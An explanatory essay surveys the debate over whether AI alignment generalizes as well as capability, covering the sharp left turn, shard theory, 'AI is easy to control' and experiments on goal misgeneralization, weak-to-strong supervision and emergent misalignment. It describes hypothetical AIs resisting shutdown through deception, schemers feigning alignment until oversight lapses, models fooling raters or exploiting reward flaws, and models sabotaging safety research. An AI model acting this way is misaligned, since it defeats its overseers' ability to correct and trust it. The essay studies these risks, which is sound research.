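# Are AI capabilities and alignment separable, or is alignment another learned skill?

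## The argument that capabilities generalize further than alignment

An AI system's capability is how well it can achieve whatever goals it has. Its alignment is the degree to which it pursues what its developers intend. A system can understand those intentions without pursuing them, just as a con artist can understand a victim's wishes. AI safety researchers disagree about whether alignment will keep pace with capability as systems become more general. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect a system's competence to carry over to new situations, but not the goals its developers intended. Their critics think that a neural network learns values from data the same way it learns everything else, and perhaps more easily.

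Developers train a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. During pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text. A score called the loss measures how far off each prediction was, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss. The resulting model can continue almost any text, helpful or vicious. Developers then train it to behave as they want, commonly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict those ratings, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also train recent models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and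 programming.

No training set covers everything a model will meet in use. Generalization means carrying learned behaviour over to situations unlike those in training, and good results in training do not guarantee it. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues point out in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that two networks can do equally well on the same training data while computing their answers in essentially different ways. Such networks will then behave differently elsewhere.

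People who ask whether capability and alignment are "separable" may be asking whether a system can stay competent but stop pursuing the intended goals when it leaves its training conditions, whether training for one property worsens or improves the other, or whether researchers can measure or make progress on one without the other. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The MIRI argument concerns the first.

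### The sharp left turn

Soares, who then ran MIRI, set out the argument in June 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and so to threaten the entire world largely on its own. It would probably need no specific training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. He calls this point the sharp left turn, and he predicts that the system's alignment will fail to generalize along with its abilities. The AI would not need to rewrite its own code to get there, since humans outstrip other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

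Soares's explanation is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. A simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie many separate facts about pooling and sharing apples. Training a system on almost any difficult task therefore tends to make it generally competent, and Soares likens this tendency to an "attractor well" that systems slide into.

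General competence is useful for nearly any objective, so the pull towards competence does not determine which objective a system ends up with. Nothing of similar strength pulls the objective towards what the developers want.

Better planning can also weaken the safeguards already in place. A system with almost any objective will achieve less of it if someone switches the system off, so a competent planner has a reason to avoid shutdown. Developers may have trained the system to accept shutdown, but Soares expects its planning to override that training unless someone solves the underlying technical problem first.

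He illustrates this with a fictional team called OpenMind. The team trains its AI systems in video games and simulated environments, and finds it easy to make them pursue an objective described in English. It trains them to let characters designated as operators remove them from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It also finds that they learn to answer moral questions as readily as any others. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. It had been trained not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and that training still works because accurate beliefs help with any objective. But the shutdown training stops working, and the system starts trying to avoid shutdown, by deception if that is useful.

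Soares does not think the problem is unsolvable. He compares it to mastering an ordinary scientific field, and says he is pessimistic because so few people work on the hard parts. The OpenMind story invites the complaint that his view is unfalsifiable, since every success in testing fits it. Soares anticipates this and replies that he is naming in advance the results that would not reassure him. One is a language model's skill with moral questions, because answering them shows knowledge of human values, not pursuit of them. He concedes that his model has an "inconvenient property", which is that sceptics are likely to remain sceptical until it is too late. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that perhaps seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn could too, but of these thresholds he says only that he hopes to know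 them when he sees them. Models have become far more capable since 2022, but because he specified no threshold, it is hard to say whether their record counts against his view by his own criteria.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, complained that some people revise their views sharply after failures of alignment but do not revise them after successes. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and was speaking for himself.) The complaint seems fair, and it limits the OpenMind argument. If good behaviour before the turn is weak evidence about behaviour after it, then so is much of the bad behaviour seen before the turn.

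Yudkowsky gave a different reason for the same asymmetry, also in June 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe. A model with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which raise the loss, and gradient descent corrects the belief. In Yudkowsky's phrase, reality "hits back". A wrong goal need not cause any errors. Suppose one network aims to help its users and another aims to get high ratings from them. If the most helpful answers in training also get the highest ratings, the two networks give the same answers and incur the same loss, so gradient descent has nothing to correct. The difference shows only in cases training did not cover. Researchers call this outcome goal misgeneralization, and they had already produced it in small systems by then. Many different goals are also stable under reflection, so a system that examines its own goal will not necessarily find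 fault with it.

Training also corrects goals to some extent. Developers include human ratings in the loss, so training penalizes a model that insults its users. But ratings reflect what people approved of, and a model can sometimes get a higher rating by deceiving the rater. Human feedback therefore corrects goals only as far as raters can tell good conduct from conduct that just looks good. A failure of capability, such as a bridge that collapses, does not depend on anyone's judgement in the same way.

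### What the prediction requires

The sharp left turn bundles several predictions together, and a reader could accept some and reject others. The alignment team at Google DeepMind divided it into three claims, the first with two optional additions:

- Claim 1: capabilities will generalize to many domains, including ones for which nobody optimized the system. They may do so in all domains at the same time (1a), and in an abrupt transition instead of continuously (1b).
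- Claim 2: the methods that kept earlier systems aligned will stop working as this happens.
- Claim 3: humans will be unable to prevent the transition or align the system through it, either because they do not notice in time or because they notice and cannot make progress on alignment fast enough.

The team also suggested that capabilities could spread widely if an AI did much of its learning outside the training process, for instance by writing notes to itself and building on them. A bottleneck, they proposed, could make the transition abrupt. For example, a model might improve steadily at many skills while understanding little about its own situation. Once it understood that it was an AI, and how its developers trained and deployed it, it could suddenly use all those skills in its plans.

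Victoria Krakovna, a member of the team, later compared this list with the team's own account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. That account depends on Claims 1 and 3, but not on 1a or 1b. It probably depends only on a weaker form of Claim 2, in which alignment techniques fail in some way to apply to more powerful systems. For example, tools for inspecting a network's internals might miss deceptive reasoning. Krakovna doubts that most such failures would happen because the techniques were fundamentally inadequate. Much of the worry therefore remains without the assumption of suddenness. This matters for the dispute over evolution, a good part of which is about suddenness.

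### The dispute over evolution

Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is success at passing on one's genes, directly or through relatives. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and in their surroundings those drives served fitness well, though apes could not reason about fitness. Humans can, but they still do not eat or have sex for its sake, and they invented condoms. Soares's central analogy is that evolution optimized hard for fitness and produced a generally intelligent creature that wants other things. He also takes evolution as evidence of a sudden gain in capability, because animal airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity began rising much faster once humans had machines.

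In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) rejects both uses of the analogy. He argues that nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Only genes pass to the next generation, and selection changes them slowly. Human culture let people pass on more of what they learned, and Pope estimates how much faster this is than genetic change. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns becomes a lasting part of culture, that leaves about 120,000 updates, so culture still changes roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. The estimate treats a brain update and a generation of selection as equally informative, which Pope thinks understates the advantage of brains.

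Pope argues that the human jump came from an enormous waste of learning that suddenly stopped, and he sees no comparable waste in AI development. To repeat evolution's result, developers would have to build an inner learning process whose training objective made no mention of human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process that shapes it, and let it run unsupervised. Researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop. One well-known method spent 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner loop, but later work matched its performance with almost no inner-loop computation. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but each uses so much more computation than the last that reusing the old computation would add comparatively little. Pope compares those who worry to a car maker who hears that a rival's cars sometimes exploded, then learns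 that the rival had fitted landmines as hubcaps, so the explosions are no evidence that cars in general tend to explode.

As for goals, Pope denies that evolution trained humans in one environment and deployed them in another. Brains keep learning throughout life, from rewards and prediction errors. Pope therefore argues that a person who grows up among supermarkets is a new training run on new data, rather than a hunter-gatherer model deployed in a new environment. If so, differences in behavior between ancient and modern people are not evidence of how a single trained system behaves after deployment.

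Pope accepts that AI capabilities could take off quickly if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out new training data that gives them useful skills. He thinks the second is riskier, because models get their values mostly from data. Even so, he expects alignment techniques to keep working. He lists eight of them, including RLHF, and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance, except for techniques that depend on the details of a network's internals. He urges researchers to test pairs of techniques and advances. His prediction was based on judgement rather than measurement, and it covered ordinary engineering advances at the level of 2023.

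The essay won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest and drew detailed replies. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, places its account of human evolution between "speculative" and "wrong". Animals already had ways to pass on what they learned, including parental teaching and imitation. In monkeys, about a tenth of the neurons in certain areas of the cortex respond both when the animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action, which suggests a wide channel for copying behaviour. If using this channel more would have helped so much, it is odd that animals did not evolve to do so. Kulveit suggests instead that culture began a second evolutionary search, running on many brains at once, which found fire, symbolic language and trade. Such a search might depend on finding a particular starting point by chance, which would make sudden jumps more likely, not less. Most of the animal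 channels carry far less information than speech, so I think it overstates the case to call the original account refuted.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects to the claim that evolution provides no evidence. He argues that people would have been reassured if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and humans had consciously pursued genetic fitness, so the opposite outcome must be some evidence too. Pope can answer that the outcome adds nothing once people know the mechanism and know that it does not apply to AI. That answer is logically sound, but Kulveit disputes that people know the mechanism. Mowshowitz also finds the two routes to fast takeoff suspiciously similar to culture, since an AI that improves AI training resembles humans working out how to teach other humans. If every person is a fresh training run, a learner's goals depend heavily on the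 details of its data and circumstances. Developers will keep changing both as they build more capable systems, and Mowshowitz does not see why that should reassure anyone.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training for us to draw detailed lessons from it, and proposes a different analogy. In it, a demigod named Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that learns throughout life and innate drives that steer that learning, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests the design in the Africa of the time, adjusts it, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, hormonal contraception, and people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she installed.

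Ev stands for the programmers of a future AI, and the innate drives stand for the rewards they choose. The objection about separate training runs doesn't apply to the story, because Ev designed the learning process itself and its results still surprised her. Byrnes traces the surprise to a loop in which people generate ideas, keep the ones that hold up, and build further ideas on those. The loop works in any field because experiments and consistency checks expose false ideas. But it also keeps producing options that Ev never tested, such as new pleasures, and no experiment reveals when these go against her purpose. In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available models lacked the full loop because they could not permanently revise their knowledge while using it.

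Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think that Ev should be fairly content, because humans have not died out, most still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets. Byrnes answers that her contentment depends on purposes the story doesn't specify, but that she would be surprised whatever they were. He gives more weight to the fact that Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, while AI developers can watch their systems. He thinks this difference partly explains why others, such as Beren Millidge, hold that alignment generalizes further than capabilities.

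### Self-correction

Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the internals of neural networks, published a version of the argument on 19 August 2026 that uses evolution only as an illustration. His essay, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, written at the company Goodfire AI, starts from the fact that developers never fully understand their own training environments. Labels contain mistakes, programs contain bugs, and models find strategies that nobody considered. Models still become more capable despite these problems. If a team means to train a model on weather records and accidentally uses Spanish Wikipedia instead, the model will know less about weather than the team hoped, but it will still have learned something. A model can even become cleverer by deceiving its supervisor.

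Bushnaq argues that alignment has no such tolerance, because errors in the training signal change what the model comes to want. Human raters may reward agreeableness more than sincerity. A model with something like human empathy might spend effort wondering whether endless calculus exercises were the best use of its time, and training might then favour a less human-like model that cared only about the exercises. Training may therefore select against the motives its designers hoped to instil, even before the model meets an unfamiliar situation.

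Another difference is that a competent model can correct flaws in its own capabilities without supervision. Bushnaq imagines a model that has learned a sound method for calculating logarithms, but has also learned a false rule from its training data, that the answers almost always begin with the digit 2. When the rule gives a wrong answer, some code fails, or a simulated suspension bridge behaves absurdly in a storm. The model then finds the error and stops relying on the rule, because the rule interferes with its task.

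He then imagines a model whose developers tried to teach it niceness with slightly contaminated data. It has come to value seeming nice, and also making people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice the second desire, but no practical failure, such as a collapsing bridge, shows that the desire is a mistake. The model uses the values it already has to decide what to change about itself, so it might discard either desire or merge the two into something new. Small flaws in values therefore tend to persist as a model works, unlike small flaws in capability, which tend to shrink.

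These are thought experiments, and the contrast is sharpest for a model that works without oversight. As long as people keep checking a model's conduct and retraining it, they supply some of the outside correction that its values lack, though only for problems they can detect. Bushnaq also considers a model that wants to have whatever values its trainers intended. Such a model would treat a stray desire as an error to find and remove, much as the other model treats its rule about logarithms. But the developers would first have to use the same imperfect training to instil that wish cleanly enough for it to prevail over the model's other desires.

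## The argument that alignment is learned like any other skill

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose think developers control what an AI learns much more closely than Bushnaq's examples suggest. In *AI is easy to control*, a late 2023 essay on their AI Optimists website, they put the risk of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1% and call it "a tail risk worth considering, but not the dominant source of risk".

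Pope and Belrose compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents cannot adjust a child's synapses. They can only set an example, reward and punish, and hope the child draws the right lesson, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. The developers of a neural network can read all its weights, the internal numbers that gradient descent adjusts, and can calculate how to change each one to make a desired behaviour more likely. They also choose everything the network sees. After an experiment they can restore the network to its earlier state and try something else, which no psychologist can do with a person. Pope and Belrose reason that if crude tools work tolerably well on children, far better ones should work on AI.

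### Secret plans and gradient descent

Suppose an AI is secretly planning to kill people. Pope and Belrose argue that the circuitry behind the plan doesn't improve the AI's performance in training, so gradient descent will dismantle it and reuse the parts for something that does.

Pope has also argued that schemers are unlikely to form. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had suggested that training might favour them, because a huge number of goals would each give an AI a reason to perform well until training ended. Pope replies that networks favour short computations. A computation that needs every layer of a network fits in only one position, while one that needs half the layers can sit at many different depths, so many more settings of the weights produce the shorter one. A schemer has to work out that good performance serves its real goal before it performs, and an AI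 that simply wants to do the task can skip that reasoning.

*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a critical response, accepts that gradient descent will find networks with low loss. But an AI with an unrelated goal may score well because it understands that a high score will help it later. Gradient descent then improves its ability to score without changing its goal. The argument that gradient descent dismantles idle circuitry therefore works best against an AI that spends effort on plotting during training, because an AI that has a different goal but does not yet have a reason to plot has no idle circuitry to remove.

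Soares objected to the emphasis on reading the weights. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), he wrote that having the weights is very different from understanding them, and that research into networks' internals is slow. He also expected that research to help people make AI more capable before it helps them align it, since wasteful or duplicated computation should be easy to spot. Pope answered in the comments that Soares had misread the essay, and that gradient descent gives its user more control even if the user doesn't know how the network works inside.

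Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, tried to separate the facts from the labels. Explaining why a language model answers "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades, whereas engineers can usually explain quickly why an aircraft pitches to the left in thin air. But engineers can run gradient descent on a language model, which nobody can do on a mouse's brain. He thinks neither fact alone justifies optimism or pessimism. Pope's clarification answers the complaint about understanding, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's point about goals that never affect the loss.

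### Rewards that favour the wrong thing

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, agreed with much of the essay in a comment on Byrnes's post. He accepted that developers have advantages over parents, that evolution is a misleading guide to much of the problem, and that an AI should have little trouble imitating human value judgements. He was less sure that anyone understands the biases of neural networks well enough to rule out schemers.

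Marks worries more about rewards that favour the wrong thing. Human values being easy to learn does not help if raters prefer answers that only look good. Like Yudkowsky, he also worries about pairs of goals that have always earned the same reward, such as making people happy and getting them to press a thumbs-up button. Pope and Belrose might expect a network to favour the simpler goal, but both are simple once a model knows enough about the world. The problem could also appear suddenly as models grow, because a model cannot value a button it does not know about, and training cannot reward it for fooling raters until it can fool them well.

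Marks and the essay also disagree about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its developers' rules. Pope and Belrose count jailbreaks as a method of control, so they don't see them as evidence that AI is hard to control. Pope compares the contest between developers and users to table tennis, where the ball's changes of direction don't show that the ball is hard to control. Marks replies that the developers wanted a model that would never produce racist text, whatever the prompt, and that they have failed if a little pressure produces it. Marks has the stronger argument on generalization, because a jailbreak puts the model in a situation unlike those in training, and the behaviour its developers intended disappears.

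### Whether the case depends on language models

Byrnes mainly objects that the essay treats the properties of present language models as evidence about all future AI. He expects powerful AI to be more like a brain, in that it would learn continually from rewards, plan using a model of the world, and change its own weights as it worked. A person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it, so the argument about dismantled circuitry apparently fails for brains. A person can also discover something important while staring into space, and if an AI could do the same, developers would constrain it less by controlling what it sees. Such an AI would also keep learning after an experiment, so the results would describe an earlier version of it. Byrnes asked Pope and Belrose to agree in advance that their essay would not apply if developers trained powerful AI in a substantially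 different way.

Belrose refused, replying to Byrnes that the arguments hold for almost any AI if developers can directly adjust its circuitry. Developers can interrupt the AI's reasoning, make it explain itself in human language, or return it to an earlier state. They can also test continual learning by letting an AI learn for a while in different environments and observing the result. Belrose concedes that continual learning is less stable, but says the instability harms capability too. She argues that anyone who expects it to harm alignment more, and in ways that testing would miss, needs a specific argument for that.

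Byrnes gave part of such an argument to another commenter, Kaj Sotala, who doubted that reading the morning paper would invalidate a year's study of someone's mind. Byrnes replied that a better comparison is how people change over years. If companies could clone adults, he thinks they would mostly want a capable generalist who could learn any job, because no catalogue of experts would include one who knew all of rural Florida zoning law, anti-lock brakes and hurricane preparedness. Future AIs would likewise keep learning in countless settings that no standard test had covered. This explains how changes could go unnoticed, but to show that the changes would damage alignment more than capability, critics still need the claim that practical failures expose false beliefs more reliably than bad goals.

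Pope and Belrose expect each generation of controllable AI to help control the next, even at very high levels of capability. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agrees that this works if each generation can make the next one properly aligned. It may not work if each generation can only prevent the next from causing a catastrophe while people use it. If every AI smarter than humans were only pretending to be aligned, and turned on people once its tasks became too hard for them to oversee, the safeguards would look successful until the stage at which they mattered most. Marks called this probably his biggest disagreement with Pope and Belrose, and asked for a better reason to expect success than the general usefulness of trial and error. Byrnes thinks the figure of 1% would be too low even if alignment had an easy technical solution, because some people would not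 use it.

### Shard theory

In 2022 Pope and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, published shard theory, an account of how values form. They say that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. This differs from the common description of reinforcement learning as teaching a system to want reward. When a toddler sees a carton of juice, grabs it and tastes sugar, the reward strengthens the computations that recognised the juice and moved the hand. After many such episodes, the sight of juice reliably pushes the child to reach for it. Pope and Turner call this kind of learned influence a shard. Other shards form around parents, friends, games and promises, and different ones become active in different situations.

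People do not necessarily want reward itself. Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic than Pope, makes the same observation in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, where he says that he does not want to take cocaine even though it would strongly stimulate his brain's reward system. Marks likewise thinks that people learn drives that their reward systems do not specify, such as empathy and revenge, and that AI systems learn comparable drives.

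According to shard theory, values form from the same training episodes as skills, so a model rewarded for helping people in thousands of situations has strengthened many computations concerned with helping people. If the theory is right, imperfect training would leave a mixture of motives, much of it what the developers wanted, and would be unlikely to produce a single alien goal. This would undermine the picture that the MIRI argument tends to suggest, in which training produces a powerful general planner whose goal is a free parameter that could be set to almost anything.

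The main objection is that the mixture of motives may not last. A system that carries out long plans has to settle conflicts among its motives, and the theory does not guarantee that the humane ones will win. Bushnaq's model, which wanted both to seem nice and to make people depend on it, faced this kind of conflict. Soares imagines an AI trained on a vast record of the thoughts of the mathematician John von Neumann. It might reproduce his way of thinking perfectly and use it to notice that it is not human and that unfamiliar creatures want its help, then ask what it really wants before helping them. Patterns of thought learned from a person could produce quite different behavior in a system with different underlying motives.

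Byrnes also doubts the human evidence, because he attributes human kindness largely to innate, evolved social drives. He guesses that describing these drives would take a few hundred lines of rough code, which nobody yet knows how to write. If he is right, developers can learn little from the success of ordinary upbringing about an AI without those drives.

### Whether judging is easier than achieving

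Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that, contrary to MIRI's claim, alignment probably generalizes further than capability. The essay was prompted by a passing conjecture in a paper on RLHF that reward models usually generalize better than the models they train. Millidge's central reason is that judging an outcome is easier than achieving it. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and people can usually tell whether an imagined situation would be good without knowing how to bring it about. Byrnes gives the example of a super-plague, which he firmly opposes although he has no idea how to make one. An AI could similarly have sound preferences about things well beyond its abilities.

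Millidge gives four other reasons:

- Reward models are easy to build. Developers often add only a small network, or even a single layer, to a large language model, and it works well.
- An AI can handle uncertainty about values by treating doubtful outcomes as bad, which usually costs little. Acting effectively under uncertainty demands much more precision.
- People rarely mistake bad situations for good ones. Most of their problems come from not knowing what they want or being unable to get it.
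- Young children know what they want long before they can get it.

The small reward models are useful evidence because an addition that small must draw on knowledge of human preferences that the larger model already has. The claim about people's mistakes is weaker. Byrnes points out that governments fund research on dangerous viruses even though, in his view, the risks of the research greatly exceed its benefits. They have the technical competence to stop it but do not want to.

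The comparison between judging an outcome and achieving it works best when someone has already described the outcome. Judging a plan requires foreseeing its results, and *Some quick thoughts* doubts that a weaker model could do this for a plan from a far more capable one. Even if a model can judge outcomes well, that ability might not control what it does. The model could correctly predict that people would hate its plan, and use that prediction only to hide the plan from them.

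A separate reward model does influence what the trained model does, but training then rewards the trained model for finding the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model judges 99 answers in 100 correctly, training may lead the trained model towards the one it misjudges. Millidge concedes that a reward model may have weaknesses that another model can exploit, especially when the other model is much more powerful and nothing restrains it, and he regards such a difference in power as typical of current systems. He also says he does not fully understand how to instil values in the parts of an AI that act without explicit planning. His firmest conclusion is that AI is increasingly unlikely to misunderstand human values as it becomes more capable.

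### Understanding and caring

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should revise their views, even though they say they never expected AI to misunderstand human values. Yudkowsky had written in 2007 about a machine that grants wishes literally. When someone asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, it blows up the building and throws her clear. The story illustrates that no short instruction captures everything people care about, and Barnett read MIRI's early work as treating the specification of human values as a major obstacle. But GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. Barnett concluded that developers now had a usable specification that they could question and inspect, and that this part of the problem had been easier than MIRI implied.

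Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always assumed a superintelligence would know what people want, and that the hard part was making it act accordingly. Soares gave the same answer to Pope and Belrose, again using contraception as his example.

Barnett's claim was narrower than that answer suggests. Developers need a target for training, and a model that can judge a wide range of situations gives them a better one than a list of rules. But the target helps only if the trained system pursues it, and Barnett's evidence was about how models judge situations, not whether they pursue the target.

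In their essay, Pope and Belrose argued that values are among the first things a network learns, a point Pope complained Soares had missed. They reasoned that people discuss values constantly, that nearly everyone in a society shares them, and that they cannot be very complicated because children absorb them within a few years. Pope expects an AI to connect such simple ideas to its decisions long before it could destroy civilization. One reader of the exchange objected that the essay's examples, in which models evaluate actions and grasp moral rules, show only that models understand values. Learning values early also helps only if they survive later training. *Some quick thoughts* sees no reason for gradient descent to preserve them when it replaces a model's old methods with more general ones that score just as well.

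Another commenter there argued that helpful behaviour is itself evidence of caring, and that GPT-4 carries out requests as well as understanding them. When a stranger helps someone in trouble, that person reasonably becomes a little more confident that the stranger cares, without inspecting the stranger's brain. The commenter asked what evidence would persuade the sceptics, short of a nearly complete account of a model's internals. One sceptic said a good theoretical argument would, such as the argument that animals care about their offspring because genes for that care spread. The commenter replied that AI training selects for helpfulness even more directly. The sceptic answered that natural selection continues to act on animals, while an AI may change its circumstances and escape the pressure that shaped it.

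In 2025 a commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that models learn from millions of personal anecdotes, legal judgments and works of philosophy, which are a far more detailed guide than the crude drives in his story about Ev. Byrnes replied that this detail does not show whether a motive will survive once an AI repeatedly changes its own ideas and options. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, he says that today's language models are mild because they imitate people. He argues that to go far beyond human knowledge, an AI would have to search for whatever actions achieve its aims, and that such a search tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

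### How much autonomy each side assumes

Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how independently AI will work. Many optimists picture people involved at nearly every step, so when an AI discovers something that creates a new option, someone can say whether they want it. The pessimists picture an AI that builds on its own discoveries for a long time without asking. For AI trained like today's language models, Byrnes finds many claims from both sides plausible.

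He illustrates independent learning with a group of mathematicians who are locked in a building for a month with pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics. An AI can make similar progress with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, but no comparable checker exists for law, business or military strategy. In 2026 he proposed a harder test, which is to seal millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and see whether they develop new sciences. He thinks they could not. If developers added a way for the models to decide which new ideas to keep, he expects that it would have to select for results and that the influence of human text would fade over the centuries. A commenter objected that people sealed in such a world would also select for results, but that their social instincts would restrain them, and that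 models which imitate people might inherit some of that restraint.

*You can’t imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) led to a related argument about memory. Byrnes imagined a model whose training data contained no linear algebra and which was then given textbooks on it. He predicted that the model could not extend the subject, because its weights would stay fixed and it would start each new step without any real grasp of the concepts. Another participant replied that the model could write explanations to itself and build on them, and that further training could improve this skill. Byrnes also noted that mathematicians had not yet seen language models produce useful new conceptual frameworks.

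In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The result shows AI helping to extend mathematics far beyond its training data, but it does not show open-ended learning without people. Lean supplied the outside judgement that Byrnes says most fields lack, and *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search.

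## Experiments on whether aligned behaviour generalizes

Both sides predict how a model will behave in situations its training did not cover. Researchers have tested small versions of these predictions since 2021, usually by training a model in one setting, changing something, and measuring how it behaves.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The earliest demonstrations of goal misgeneralization came from simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end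 of the level, which in training had always earned the same reward as getting the coin.

An agent that ignores coins still collects many of them by accident. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the test with an agent trained on 100,000 levels, the agent got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, and a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

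The agent stayed competent without pursuing the intended goal, as expected under the MIRI argument. But Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. A replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. This fits Pope's view that values come from data. However, the remedy depends on knowing which feature to vary, and some habits are harder to break. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, and it kept relying on location until they varied the cheese's position over quite a large area.

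A game agent is also a poor stand-in for a language model. It learned from pixels alone and had no way to tell that its designers cared about coins, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want. It is also unclear whether the agent had a single goal. One part of it estimated how promising each situation was, and those estimates were highest near the end wall. But a separate part chose its actions, and when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

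### Weak supervisors and strong students

People may eventually have to train models whose work they cannot judge reliably. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated this problem at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with good supervision. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

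(student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (well-supervised score − supervisor's score).

Suppose the small supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly and the large model would reach 80% with correct labels. If the large model reaches 70% with the supervisor's labels, it has recovered (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or half the gap. If it only copies the supervisor's answers, it stays at 60% and recovers none of the gap.

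On 22 language tasks, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, including those that contradicted the supervisor's labels. When the researchers trained students as reward models for ChatGPT, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

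The language results support Pope and Belrose. Pretraining had already taught the large model most of what it needed, so crude labels were enough to bring out the ability. But the weakest result came from reward modelling, the task closest to how developers align models in practice. This is some evidence against Millidge's claim that judging outcomes generalizes easily, although the experiment measured only how well poor supervision brings out good judgement. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

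They also saw students learn their supervisors' mistakes. On the language tasks, larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses such results mathematically. It traces the main limits to the supervisor's quality and the training objective, and recommends stopping training before the student fits the supervisor's errors too closely.

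Two differences from the real problem could make the results too optimistic. The students' pretraining data included plenty of human-level work, while superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out. Future models will also be very good at predicting what a human rater would say, so they may copy human errors more easily than these students copied a small model's. The experiment measured correct answers, so it provides little evidence about whether a model that can produce the right answer will act on it.

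### Bad behaviour that spreads

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in areas unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) reviews this study and later ones, in which models trained on one narrow kind of misbehaviour went on to give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research. In one case, the wider misbehaviour began at about the point in training when the model learned to exploit flaws in its reward.

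A common explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to play many characters, and later training selects one of them. Training on bad code or bad advice might then teach the model that it is playing a bad character. Some evidence for this comes from activity inside the networks. One team found patterns that correspond to toxic characters, and strengthening those patterns made misbehaviour more common across many tasks. Another found that training on bad advice had suppressed patterns linked to ordinary, helpful advice-giving, and that reactivating them restored the good behaviour. A model is also less likely to misbehave unasked later if researchers tell it to misbehave during training, perhaps because obeying an instruction implies less about its character.

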